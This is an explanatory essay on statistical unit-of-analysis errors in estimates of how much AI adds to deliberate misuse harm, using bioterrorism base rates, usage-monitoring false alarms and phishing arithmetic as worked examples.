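# Unit of Analysis Errors in Back-of-the-Envelope Estimates of AI Misuse Uplift

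## How a misuse estimate is built and what each number counts

A back-of-the-envelope estimate of AI misuse uplift multiplies a few numbers to calculate roughly how much AI adds to the harm people cause on purpose, for instance through cyberattacks or the release of a pathogen. AI companies, governments and independent researchers want such estimates because test results alone do not settle whether a model is safe to release. A test can show that a model solves a certain class of hacking exercise, or that students with a chatbot finish more of a laboratory task than students without one, but it does not measure harm. Estimating harm also requires figures for how many people might try an attack, how often they would try, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage would follow.

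The numbers in a misuse estimate usually come from different sources, such as a crime database, a trial with volunteers or an expert's guess. Each number's unit of analysis is the thing it describes, which may be an attempt, a person, a group, a test answer, a target or a year. A unit of analysis error occurs when a number about one unit is used as if it were about another, as when the share of groups that succeed is used as the share of attempts that succeed. The calculation still produces a result, which often looks reasonable.

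### The standard product

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the usual form of the calculation for misuse:

harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

They started from a three-term formula common in other risk fields: how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to reach its end, and how bad the outcome is. They split the first term in two because AI could increase the number of attackers and could also let each one work faster, and experts can judge those two effects more accurately separately than together.

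In the invented example below, the actors are groups. An attempt is one effort by one group, from first preparations until the group succeeds, fails or gives up.

| Factor | Unit | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | groups | 50 | 75 |
| Attempts per actor per year | attempts per group per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of success | successes per attempt | 2% | 3% |
| Harm per success | dollars per success | $10 million | $10 million |
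| Product | dollars per year | $20 million | $45 million |

The units cancel from the top down. Multiplying groups by attempts per group per year gives attempts per year, which is 100 without AI and 150 with it. Multiplying that by successes per attempt gives successes per year, which is 2 without AI and 4.5 with it. Multiplying that by dollars per success gives dollars per year.

This cancelling is a useful but limited check, because a percentage doesn't show its unit. "2%" might be a share of attempts, of groups or of test answers. Loose vocabulary adds to the problem, since writers on AI misuse use "rate" for both attempts per group per year and the chance of success. In *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewing medical trials, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) try to keep "rate" for the frequency of events over a measured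 period and "risk" for the probability of an outcome. By that usage, attempts per group per year is a rate and can exceed one, while the chance of success is a risk and can be at most one.

RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005) uses a similar, older product from counterterrorism, in which risk is threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way within a set period. Vulnerability is the probability of damage given that attack, and consequence is the expected damage given an attack that does damage. Multiplying the three gives expected harm per year. Threat is counted per target because the US Department of Homeland Security had to divide grants among cities and needed to know what was under threat. RAND observed that intelligence agencies more often think in groups of attackers, since their job is to find and stop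 them. Estimates of AI misuse mostly count attackers too. An annual attack probability for one stadium therefore cannot go straight into the four-factor product, which covers everything the actors might attack.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods built on this formula can fail as guides to where to spend money on protection. One difficulty with any such product is that its factors may be correlated, so the product is right only if "success per attempt" is an average over attempts. For example, half of the 50 groups in the left-hand column might make one attempt a year and the other half three. If the busy groups succeed in 2.5% of attempts and the others in 0.5%, then 2% of all attempts succeed, as in the table. An analyst who averages over groups instead gets 1.5%, and an annual harm of $15 million rather than $20 million.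 If the less active groups are more careful and succeed in 5% of attempts, against 1% for the busy groups, the average over attempts is still 2%, but the average over groups is 3% and the estimated harm is $30 million.

Even when the averaging is correct, a harder form of dependence remains. More people may attack once attacks look likely to work, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not capture this link between the chance of success and the number of actors.

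The output is also an average over many hypothetical years. One success per century that causes $2 billion in harm averages $20 million a year, the same as in the left-hand column, even though 99 years in 100 would have no harm.

### Uplift, risk ratios and percentage points

Uplift is the difference between two such products: harm per year with AI minus harm per year without it. In the example, it is $25 million a year. Murray and colleagues call the product without AI the baseline. It covers attackers who make little or no use of AI, and they estimate it from historical frequencies and case studies before they consider AI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes the same comparison for a six-factor model of epidemics started by lone attackers.

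In experiments, "uplift" has a narrower meaning. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how far access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task relative to a control group. They call the term something of a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. The results can help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, or more often that one stage of it does, but not how many people will try.

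The factors' separate effects also do not add up to the total uplift. If AI changed only the number of groups in the example, annual harm would rise from $20 million to $30 million. If it changed only the chance of success, harm would also rise to $30 million. Together the two changes add $25 million, not $20 million, because the extra attempts are also more likely to succeed. This matters for interpreting the finding in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that all four factors contribute to uplift across the scenarios and none plays the key role.

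The 3% in the right-hand column is an average over all 150 attempts, and success rates may differ between groups. Suppose the original 50 groups now succeed in 4% of their 100 attempts, while the 25 less skilled newcomers drawn in by AI succeed in 1% of their 50. That gives 4 successes plus 0.5, the same 4.5 as before. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the success rate for AI-enabled attempts covers only the added attempts, and for elite intrusions it is lower than the rate for established attackers because most newcomers fail. A reader who mistook the newcomers' 1% for the overall rate would calculate 1.5 successes a year from 150 attempts and wrongly conclude that AI had reduced the number of successes.

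A change in a success rate can be expressed as a risk ratio or as a percentage-point difference. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and the percentage-point difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both have a risk ratio of 2, but the first adds 1 percentage point and the second adds 40. Over 1,000 attempts, that is 10 extra successes in the first case and 400 in the second.

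A percentage-point difference reported without its baseline can mislead just as a ratio can. Higgins and colleagues note that a two-point difference may be trivial between 58% and 60% but important between 1% and 3%. Both measures can also give impossible or unsupported results when an analyst applies them to a different population. Where 66% already succeed, no risk ratio can exceed about 1.5, so a doubling seen among novices cannot hold for experts who start there. Adding the forty points to attackers who start at 1% would make them forty-one times as successful, an effect nobody observed. If no one in the control group succeeds, which can happen when the task is hard, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

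Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. For the rise from 1% to 2%, the odds ratio is 2.02, close to the risk ratio of 2. For the rise from 40% to 80%, the risk ratio is still 2, but the odds ratio is 6. Reading that 6 as "six times as likely to succeed" overstates the result by a factor of three. Higgins and colleagues describe this misreading as quite common in published medical research.

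### Where the idea of a unit of analysis error comes from

Concern about units of analysis long predates AI. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson objected to the practice, then widespread in sociology, of using statistics about areas to draw conclusions about people. In the 1930 US census, about 10% of foreign-born residents aged ten and over were illiterate, against about 3% of the native-born. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive but weak, at 0.118. Across the 48 states, it was −0.526. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to live in states where most people could read. When the states were grouped into nine larger divisions, the correlation was −0.619.

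Robinson explained why this can happen. An area's totals give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people, but they do not determine how many people are both. Similarly, a record of how organised groups of attackers fared does not establish how their members would have fared alone.

A different version of the problem occurs in ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines a researcher testing whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A statistically significant difference between the two sets of bags is evidence only that those two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert coined the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of treating such bags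 as independent tests of depth, and found it in 27% of 176 published experimental studies, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. Fifty chatbot-assisted answers from one volunteer are likewise not fifty independent tests of the chatbot's effect.

The name "unit-of-analysis error" comes from medicine. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, trace it to a 1984 article by Whiting-O'Keefe and colleagues. It refers to trials in which researchers assign whole groups, such as schools or medical practices, to a treatment and then analyse the data as if they had assigned each person separately. People in the same group tend to respond alike, so each additional one brings less new information. The standard correction divides the sample size by a design effect:

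design effect = 1 + (average group size − 1) × intracluster correlation

The intracluster correlation measures how alike members of the same group are. In the handbook's example, a trial has 625 children in 21 classrooms, about 29.8 per classroom, and a correlation of only 0.02. The design effect is 1.576, so the treatment group of 295 children provides about as much information as 187 independent children, and the control group of 330 about as much as 209. The observed success rates remain 21% and 25%, but the standard error grows by about a quarter.

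Higgins, Li and Deeks describe a case still closer to misuse estimates in their companion chapter. In fertility trials, a woman may go through several treatment cycles, and researchers sometimes use cycles as the denominator when they should use women. The standard product is open to the same error if someone counts attempts when they should count attackers.

The error in the classroom example exaggerates certainty but doesn't change the central figure, whereas the error in Robinson's example makes the figure itself wrong, including its sign. A misuse estimate can go wrong in both ways, but a wrong central figure usually matters more, because a figure that is ten times too high makes the final answer ten times too high.

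### Three errors on one chain

Three errors of this kind recur in estimates of AI misuse: mixing rates per group with rates per attempt, leaving out base rates, and counting the same filter twice. Each can make an estimate too high or too low, as the table illustrates with invented numbers. The correct figures in that example are $20 million a year without AI and $45 million with it, an uplift of $25 million.

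A group that makes two attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once. An analyst who finds that 4% in a report on groups and applies it to the 100 annual attempts gets four successes and $40 million, double the true baseline. Another analyst who has the correct 2% per attempt but multiplies it by the 50 groups, forgetting that each tries twice, gets $10 million, half the true baseline. The error in the uplift can be larger when the figures in the two columns come from different sources. With AI, a group has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. If an analyst enters that figure in the right-hand column as a per-attempt chance and leaves the left-hand column correct, the uplift comes out near $70 million.

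A base rate is how often something happens in a defined population over a defined time, before any new factor enters. If an analyst leaves out the baseline product, the whole $45 million appears to be AI's doing, when $20 million of it would have happened anyway. The error can be much larger. If 5,000 groups have the means to attack but only 50 try in a given year, an estimate that starts from the 5,000 puts harm without AI at $2 billion a year, a hundred times too high. An analyst can also underestimate uplift by counting only new attackers and forgetting the attempts that were already happening. The 25 newcomer groups, with 50 attempts at a 1% success rate, account for only $5 million of the uplift. The other $20 million comes from established groups getting better at what they already did.

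An analyst can also count a filter twice. Suppose groups see 20% of attempts through without giving up and 10% of those succeed, which gives the 2%. Suppose too that AI raises the share they see through to 30%, which gives the 3% in the right-hand column. An analyst reasons that groups give up on most attempts, cuts the 100 attempts to 20, and then applies the 2%, which already accounts for giving up. Estimated baseline harm falls to $4 million. Murray and colleagues guard against this by leaving out any step whose ways of failing repeat those of an earlier step, and by making each probability conditional on success in the steps before it.

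If the analyst makes that slip only in the baseline, perhaps because the with-AI success rate came from a different source, the uplift rises to $41 million. Making it in both columns lowers the with-AI figure to $13.5 million and the uplift to $9.5 million, well under half the true value, but it raises the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it from the correct 2.25 to almost 3.4.

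## How many people or groups try at all

A tool that makes attackers ten times as likely to succeed may add a great deal of harm or almost none, depending on how often anyone tries. Suppose AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 10%. With ten attempts a year, successes go from one every ten years to one every year. With one attempt every 20 years, they go from one every 2,000 years to one every 200. Successes increase tenfold in both cases, but the first case adds 200 times as many per year as the second.

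Forecasters don't assume that risk rises in proportion to uplift either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents expected that if a future repeat of a laboratory trial with novices found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

Most of the published argument about attempt rates concerns biology, because biological attacks are so rare that even the number of attempts is in dispute. Cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to count them.

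### What the attack databases count

The fullest public record comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Its main database covers attackers who act independently of a state and have, or may have, an ideological motive. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024 involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. These include attacks, failed attempts, and plots that the authorities stopped or the plotters dropped. About 132 events (22.3%) involved a biological agent, but only 28 of those were attacks or attempted attacks. The record therefore gives either 3.8 biological attempts a year or 0.8, depending on whether plots count as attempts.

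About half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from person to person. The database contains no attacks with any other biological agent since 2011.

Other counts use different definitions. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, used an earlier version of the Maryland database and found 123 biological events up to 2020, 51 of them involving the toxin ricin. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 42 bioterrorism incidents and 24 biological crimes, many of them hoaxes or threats, and notes that other estimates range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States.

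| What the source counts | Source | Number | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological events, including dropped plots | Binder | about 132 | 1990–2024 | 3.8 |
| Biological events, including dropped plots | Tin and colleagues | 123 | 1990–2020 | 4.0 |
| Biological attacks and attempted attacks | Binder | 28 | 1990–2024 | 0.8 |
| Bioterrorism incidents, including hoaxes | *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | 42 | 1972–2014 | 1.0 |
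| Fatal bioterrorist attacks | Olvera | 1 | since the 1980s | under 0.03 |

The highest rate in the table is more than a hundred times the lowest, and a careless writer could call any of the table's rates "the rate of bioterrorism".

The number of events also differs from the number of groups or people. The database's total for 1998 includes 22 events that the Chinese government attributed to a single group. A companion database lists 541 identified individuals, of whom 245 pursued biological agents. Lone individuals account for 14% of the events in the main database but 34% of the people in the companion database, largely because the companion also covers ordinary criminals. Of its 184 lone individuals, 136 had criminal motives. An analyst who used the 34% as a rate for lone ideological attackers would be badly wrong.

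Attempts also cluster in time. The 593 events average 17 a year, but that average includes surges from a few organisations, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events.

### Rates per million person-years

To apply a past rate to a new population, an analyst divides the number of attempts by the number of person-years (one person observed for one year). Righetti uses this unit to compare several reference classes (sets of past cases from which to take a base rate). Righetti is estimating the share of people who, in a given year, put at least one month of serious effort into making a virus to cause an epidemic.

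Righetti estimates that 32% of those who put in a month would continue for three months and 8% for a year, which would make the rate of one-month attempts about 12 times the rate of year-long attempts. The one-month rate therefore should not be combined with a success rate for people who work for a year.

Righetti's main comparison gives about 0.01 attempts per million person-years from past plots, about 0.1 from plots against US presidents, and up to 100 from survey answers. The lowest and highest differ by a factor of 10,000.

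The 0.01 comes from the Maryland database. Righetti found 48 cases since 1993 in which someone pursued a biological agent, 13 of which involved something other than a toxin. Righetti assumed that half of those 13 people had a degree, which gives 6.5 cases. The model's 21 million graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) accumulate 630 million person-years over 30 years, so the rate is about 0.01 cases per million person-years. Few of the 13 would have wanted an epidemic, but Righetti judges that unrecorded attempts roughly make up for this. In the main text, Righetti instead gets 0.01 by dividing two cases by 200 million person-years. But Righetti assumes those two cases occurred over 30 years, in which 20 million graduates would accumulate 600 million person-years, so the result should be about 0.003.

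The 0.1 contains a larger unit error. Righetti's appendix starts from 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War and an average of 175 million American adults. That is one plot per 430 million person-years, out of almost 14 billion in total, and the appendix rounds it to one in 400 million. The main comparison instead uses 400 million as the total person-years for all 32 plots. The appendix's rate is 0.0025 per million, a fortieth of the 0.1 in the main comparison.

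Righetti's other reference classes confirm that 0.1 is out of place. The table below recalculates them from the counts in the appendix.

| Reference class | Cases | Person-years | Cases per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 | 18 million | 0.33 |
| All US mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 845 | 10.5 billion | 0.08 |
| Public US mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 158 | 10.5 billion | 0.015 |
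| Graduates pursuing non-toxin biological agents, 1993–2024 | 6.5 | 630 million | 0.010 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 32 | 13.8 billion | 0.0023 |
| Organisations that might have sought an epidemic weapon, 1970–2024 | 2.5 | 1.1 billion | 0.0022 |

Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. A rate of 0.1 would make it slightly more common than mass shootings.

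The last row also has a unit problem, because its cases are mostly organisations, such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, but its person-years are those of individual graduates. A group with 20 graduate members counts as one case, although 20 people tried.

In the survey for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated what proportion of each group they were asked about would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. For people with doctorates in laboratory biology, some answers reached or exceeded 100 per million. Righetti puts the number of such people at about 150,000, so 100 per million would mean 15 attempts a year, while 0.01 per million would mean one attempt in almost 700 years.

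Fifteen attempts a year is hard to believe. Righetti's estimates for the later stages imply that about 2.6% of attempts by such people would end in an epidemic, so 15 attempts a year would cause one every two or three years. The median expert in the same survey put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. Righetti counts epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, but that lower threshold is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question and treats their answers as an upper bound.

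Another method, used by Righetti, is to estimate how many Americans hold views that could justify an epidemic, what share of them would act violently, and what share of those would choose a pathogen. Simulating these guesses gives a median of 0.1 attempts a year among 210 million adults, or one a decade. The mean is 0.46 attempts a year, and the mean waiting time is 47 years per attempt. These figures can all be correct because the mean waiting time is not the inverse of the mean rate. Expected harm depends on the mean rate, and inverting the 47-year waiting time would give 0.02 attempts a year, more than 20 times too low.

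The appendix concludes with one attempt per billion person-years, or 0.001 per million. The model uses 0.03 for STEM graduates, 30 times as much.

### What zero events can establish

Nobody has yet caused an epidemic through terrorism. It is tempting to read this as evidence that the annual risk is negligible, but 30 years without an event rule out only fairly high rates. If the chance of an event is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 30 quiet years is (1 − p)^30. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies

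(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

which gives p = 9.5%. A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer: after n years without an event, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n, here 10% a year. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

Ten percent is a ceiling, so using it as the base rate would be as mistaken as using zero. A true rate of 0.1% a year would produce 30 quiet years 97% of the time, and a rate of 1% would do so 74% of the time, so the record barely helps to tell them apart. Lowering the ceiling to 1% would take 300 quiet years under unchanged conditions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* similarly concludes that the historical record is too thin and too mixed to test biological risk models against outcomes, and that their numbers therefore remain structured expert judgement.

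The limit also applies only to the type of event that did not happen. Thirty years without a successful epidemic attack could still include failed attempts. If 2% of attempts succeed, zero successes are compatible with up to about 150 attempts, or five a year. If every attempt would have become public and none did, the limit falls to three attempts in 30 years. For 150,000 biologists, or 4.5 million person-years, that is 0.67 attempts per million person-years.

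### Attempts nobody recorded

Most failed or abandoned attempts probably never become public. Righetti cites an FBI assessment that US state and local authorities have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they stop themselves. Binder's team used only open sources and had to recheck earlier years for cases that surfaced late. The United States accounts for 21% of events in the main database, partly because information is more accessible there. Binder thinks the country's relatively open courts explain much of its large share of known individuals.

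Righetti uses ricin as an example of undercounting. A Wikipedia list gives about eight public US incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, while some experts felt strongly that the true figure was above ten a year, more than 30 times as high. Secrecy explains only part of that difference. START's prototype database of purely criminal events, mainly from 2014 to 2023 and mostly in the United States, alone contains about 20 ricin cases, so public sources can support a US rate of one or two a year. The experts were also describing an "intention rate", and more people intend to use ricin than there are incidents, even counting incidents that never become public.

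The main database also leaves out attacks that were criminal rather than ideological, including four of the five toxin attacks aimed at a US president since 2012. That exclusion makes sense for a study of terrorism but may not for an estimate of AI misuse, because a chatbot can help a poisoner with a private grudge as easily as one with an ideological motive.

An analyst who corrects the number of attempts for undercounting also has to correct the success rate. Suppose the public record contains 20 attempts and 2 successes, a success rate of 10%, and the analyst decides that there were actually 200 attempts. Successful attacks are hard to miss, so the extra 180 attempts were almost all failures and the true success rate was about 1%. Multiplying the corrected 200 attempts by the uncorrected 10% gives 20 successes, ten times as many as occurred.

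The ricin multiplier does not apply to viruses, either. Police may come across many small poisoning cases that never reach a database, but those cases are weak evidence of how many people have secretly tried to make an epidemic pathogen.

### Whether AI changes who tries

All of these rates come from a period when biological attacks were hard for almost everyone. The University of Maryland's public *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* was last updated on 31 December 2024. If capable AI makes an attack look feasible, people who would once have dismissed the idea might attempt one, and these rates would be too low.

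Motive and skill have rarely coincided in one person. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI gives intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". Murray and colleagues ask their experts to include the less sophisticated people whom AI attracts when estimating how often attacks begin. In a scenario where AI makes STEM graduates far more capable, Righetti doubles their attempt rate from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. The rate could also jump for reasons unrelated to capability. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and one widely covered biological attack might inspire imitators.

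The main reply is that skill has spread before without a visible rise in attacks. Transformer reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 biological and biomedical doctorates a year, and that the 2001 letters are still the deadliest bioweapon attack in its modern history. Olvera adds that attackers choose the weapon most likely to work, which is nearly always a bomb, a gun, a chemical or a cyberattack. AI makes several of those easier too, so it may not shift the choice toward biology. Binder's data partly fit this argument, since of 32 plots that attackers are known to have abandoned, 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons.

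This reply is good evidence that skill does not create motive, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous rate of attempts. Ten thousand new doctorates a year for 25 years add up to roughly three million person-years. Even if none of those graduates had ever attempted an attack, the upper bound from the rule of three would be one attempt per million person-years. Among Righetti's 20 million STEM graduates, that rate would mean 20 attempts a year. People who complete a doctorate may also be less inclined to violence than the people Amodei has in mind. Olvera accepts that new kinds of actors could emerge, for instance among people destabilised by large economic changes.

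Analysts disagree on how many people could carry out an attack today. Two experts gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans have the skill and access to misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70. Most of these people will never try. Multiplying either count by a rate measured across all biologists assumes that capable people are no more willing to attack than other biologists, but several of Righetti's interviewees thought that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try.

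### Two estimates from online forums

A comment on an online forum gives a deliberately simple argument for worrying more about novices than experts. If one person in a million would kill millions given the opportunity, the 300 million Americans include 300 such people, while the 200,000 people with biology doctorates include 0.2.

The 300 is the number of people who hold a wish, with no time period attached. Converting it to attempts per year means multiplying it by the chance that each person starts an attempt in a given year. A 1% chance gives three attempts a year, which matches Righetti's past-plot rate of 0.01 per million. A chance of one in 10,000 gives one attempt in about 33 years. Using the 300 directly in a yearly calculation assumes that every one of them tries every year.

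The comparison between the two groups is valid without a time unit if both act on the wish equally often. Novices would then make 1,500 times as many attempts and would be the larger threat unless experts were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. But the commenter also assumes that the wish is equally common in both groups. Another participant objected that graduates ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme and that a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the 2001 letters.

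The other estimate concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing one that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if companies kept models of that ability behind good safeguards. The estimate is based on about 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and an increase of "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year in the chance of a similar pandemic.

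Multiplying those two inputs, 0.1 percentage points and 30 million deaths, gives 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points. Pandemics worse than COVID-19 could account for the difference, since the author stresses that most of the expected harm lies in extreme outcomes. The result depends as much on severity as on probability. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same 0.33 points would mean about 8,000 deaths a year.

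The author says that the estimate depends heavily on the number of "at-least-slightly-competent bioterrorists" but does not give that number. If the whole 0.33 points came from new attempts, and one in 100 of them caused such a pandemic, the estimate would imply one extra attempt every three years. If one in 1,000 did, it would imply more than three a year. Readers can compare these rates with the historical record, but not the figure of 100,000 deaths.

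A commenter instead compared the 100,000 additional deaths a year with deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which the commenter estimated killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. For today's population that is 2.36 million deaths a year, so 100,000 more would be an increase of about 4%. The arithmetic is right, but those deaths are overwhelmingly from natural disease and have no bearing on how many people will attempt an attack. The same 100,000 would be 50 times Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers. The commenter did not claim to know whether the estimate was too high or too low.

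### Flags are not attempts

AI companies' monitoring of what people ask their models could be an alternative to past plots as a source of attempt rates, but malicious users are so rare that most flagged users could be innocent. Suppose a service has a billion users, 100 of whom want to carry out an attack, and a filter that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The filter would flag about a million innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 would be malicious. Even if it wrongly flagged only one innocent user in a million, about 1,000 of the 1,100 flagged users would be innocent.

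Counting those flags as attempts would badly inflate an estimate. A million "attempts" a year, each with a 1% chance of success, would imply 10,000 successful attacks annually.

Subtracting the expected false alarms does not give a reliable count of malicious users. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, there would be 10,000 additional flags, a hundred times the number of malicious users. Trends in the number of flags are also unreliable, because flags double when the number of users doubles, even if none of the new users has bad intentions.

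The unit of the false-alarm rate also matters. If the 0.1% rate is per conversation and each user has 100 conversations a year, about 9.5% of innocent users, or 95 million people, will trigger at least one false alarm in a year. The same issue applies to DNA order screening, where Righetti cites tests built around common genetic tools in which a popular screening method had a false-alarm rate of 5% to 20%, compared with 0.5% for other methods. Those rates are per sequence, and a customer may order many sequences.

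Human review can reduce the number of false alarms. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the million false alarms, 10,000 innocent people remain. The 1% must be the reviewers' error rate on people the filter has already flagged. Their error rate on ordinary users would be too low, because a virology student or a crime novelist may look suspicious to both the filter and the reviewers.

Even a perfect filter would count accounts whose owners had bad intentions when they asked. That is not the number of people who put in a month of serious work, because one person may open five accounts and another may ask a single question and lose interest.

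## Success per attempt, per person, per group and per year

An attacker who fails can often try again, so a 5% success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many attackers eventually succeed. That also depends on how many times each one tries and how much their chances of success differ.

### The repeated-attempts formula

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The rest is the chance that at least one works:

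chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group that makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of failing every time and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Multiplying 20 by 5% gives 100%, or 1, which is the average number of successes per group, not the probability of at least one. Some groups have several successes and others have none. Multiplication is a good approximation of the probability when the product is small. For ten attempts at 1% each, it gives 10%, while the actual probability is 9.6%.

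The formula fails when groups differ. In every row of the invented example below, 100 groups make 20 attempts each, and 5% of all attempts succeed.

| How the 5% arises | Groups with at least one success | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| Every group succeeds in 5% of attempts | 64 | 100 |
| A quarter of groups succeed in 20% of attempts, the rest never | 25 | 100 |
| One group in twenty always succeeds, the rest never | 5 | 100 |

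If each success does separate harm, the analyst needs only the total number of successes, and differences between groups don't matter. When only a group's first success counts, for instance because the group then stops, these differences always make the number of successful groups lower than the formula gives for the average rate. This is because many of the successes included in that average are repeat successes by the most able groups.

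Learning can make the chance of success rise faster than it would over independent attempts. Righetti draws on a survey in which the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of completing a difficult virology task after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after twelve. If each three months were an independent attempt at 0.8%, the chance would be 1.6% after six months and 3.2% after twelve. The respondents evidently expected people to improve with practice. A success rate per person therefore needs a stated length of effort, just as a success rate per group needs a stated number of attempts.

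### A phishing example

Phishing emails try to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving away a password. Suppose an attacker sends one email to each employee of a company, and each email counts as one attempt. Each employee has a 5% chance of clicking, and AI makes the emails four times as effective.

| Employees who get a message | At least one click without AI | At least one click with AI | Risk ratio |
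|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

At a company with 100 employees, someone was almost certain to click anyway, so quadrupling the click rate per message raises the chance that at least one employee clicks by about half a percentage point.

It would be a mistake to conclude that better phishing hardly matters to large companies. A click does not show that the employee went on to enter a password, that the password was enough to log in, that the account led to anything valuable, or that the intruder did damage before anyone noticed. Suppose that 2% of clicks lead to a damaging intrusion. The chance per message is then 0.1% without AI and 0.4% with it, and the chance per company of 100 rises from 9.5% to 33%. Most of the fourfold uplift survives, because damaging intrusions are rare enough to leave room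 for an increase. (This assumes that the people whom only the better message fooled are as likely to take the later steps as those who would have clicked anyway.)

Employees of one company also share defences, so their results are not independent. Suppose half of all companies block the entire mailing and employees at the other half click on 10% of messages. The average is still 5% per message, but only about 50% of companies with 100 employees have at least one click. Making the messages more persuasive leaves that figure at about 50%. Delivering them to every company would double it, and would raise the click rate per message from 5% to 10%. A trial in which researchers ensure that every message arrives can measure only persuasiveness.

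### What counted as success in past plots

Righetti gives two historical success rates for biological plots that look like competing estimates of the same thing. In the University of Maryland's database, perpetrators obtained an agent in 26 of 130 biological attempts (20%). In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a survey of the twentieth century, Carus (1998) found 14 cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom (57%) acquired one.

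The database counts events, and one group can account for many of them, whereas Carus's 14 are closer to a count of actors. That difference alone could produce the gap. If every actor made four independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, 59% of actors would succeed at least once. However, neither source shows that actors made four attempts each, and the two collections also differ in the period they cover and in how cases were included.

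Carus searched open sources for every case in which someone used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent, and called his list "clearly incomplete". He could substantiate only 27 of the 54 alleged terrorist cases. The same eight acquisitions are 30% of the substantiated cases and 15% of the alleged ones, but neither figure is a success rate, because some of those cases were threats by people who may never have tried to get an agent. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 57% would run from about 33% to 79%, even if the cases were independent.

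The database and Carus probably both miss failures more often than successes. Righetti makes this point and expects 57% to be an overestimate. *Toxic Terror* (2000), a collection of case studies edited by Jonathan Tucker, describes a 1994 study of more than 244 chemical and biological incidents since the First World War. About 60% involved actual use, 30% threatened use and 10% acquisition only. The study has no category for people who tried to obtain an agent and failed, so the 60% is not the chance that a plot ends in use. Only a quarter of the incidents had political motives, and the study included the contamination of food and medicines, which requires much less than making a weapon does.

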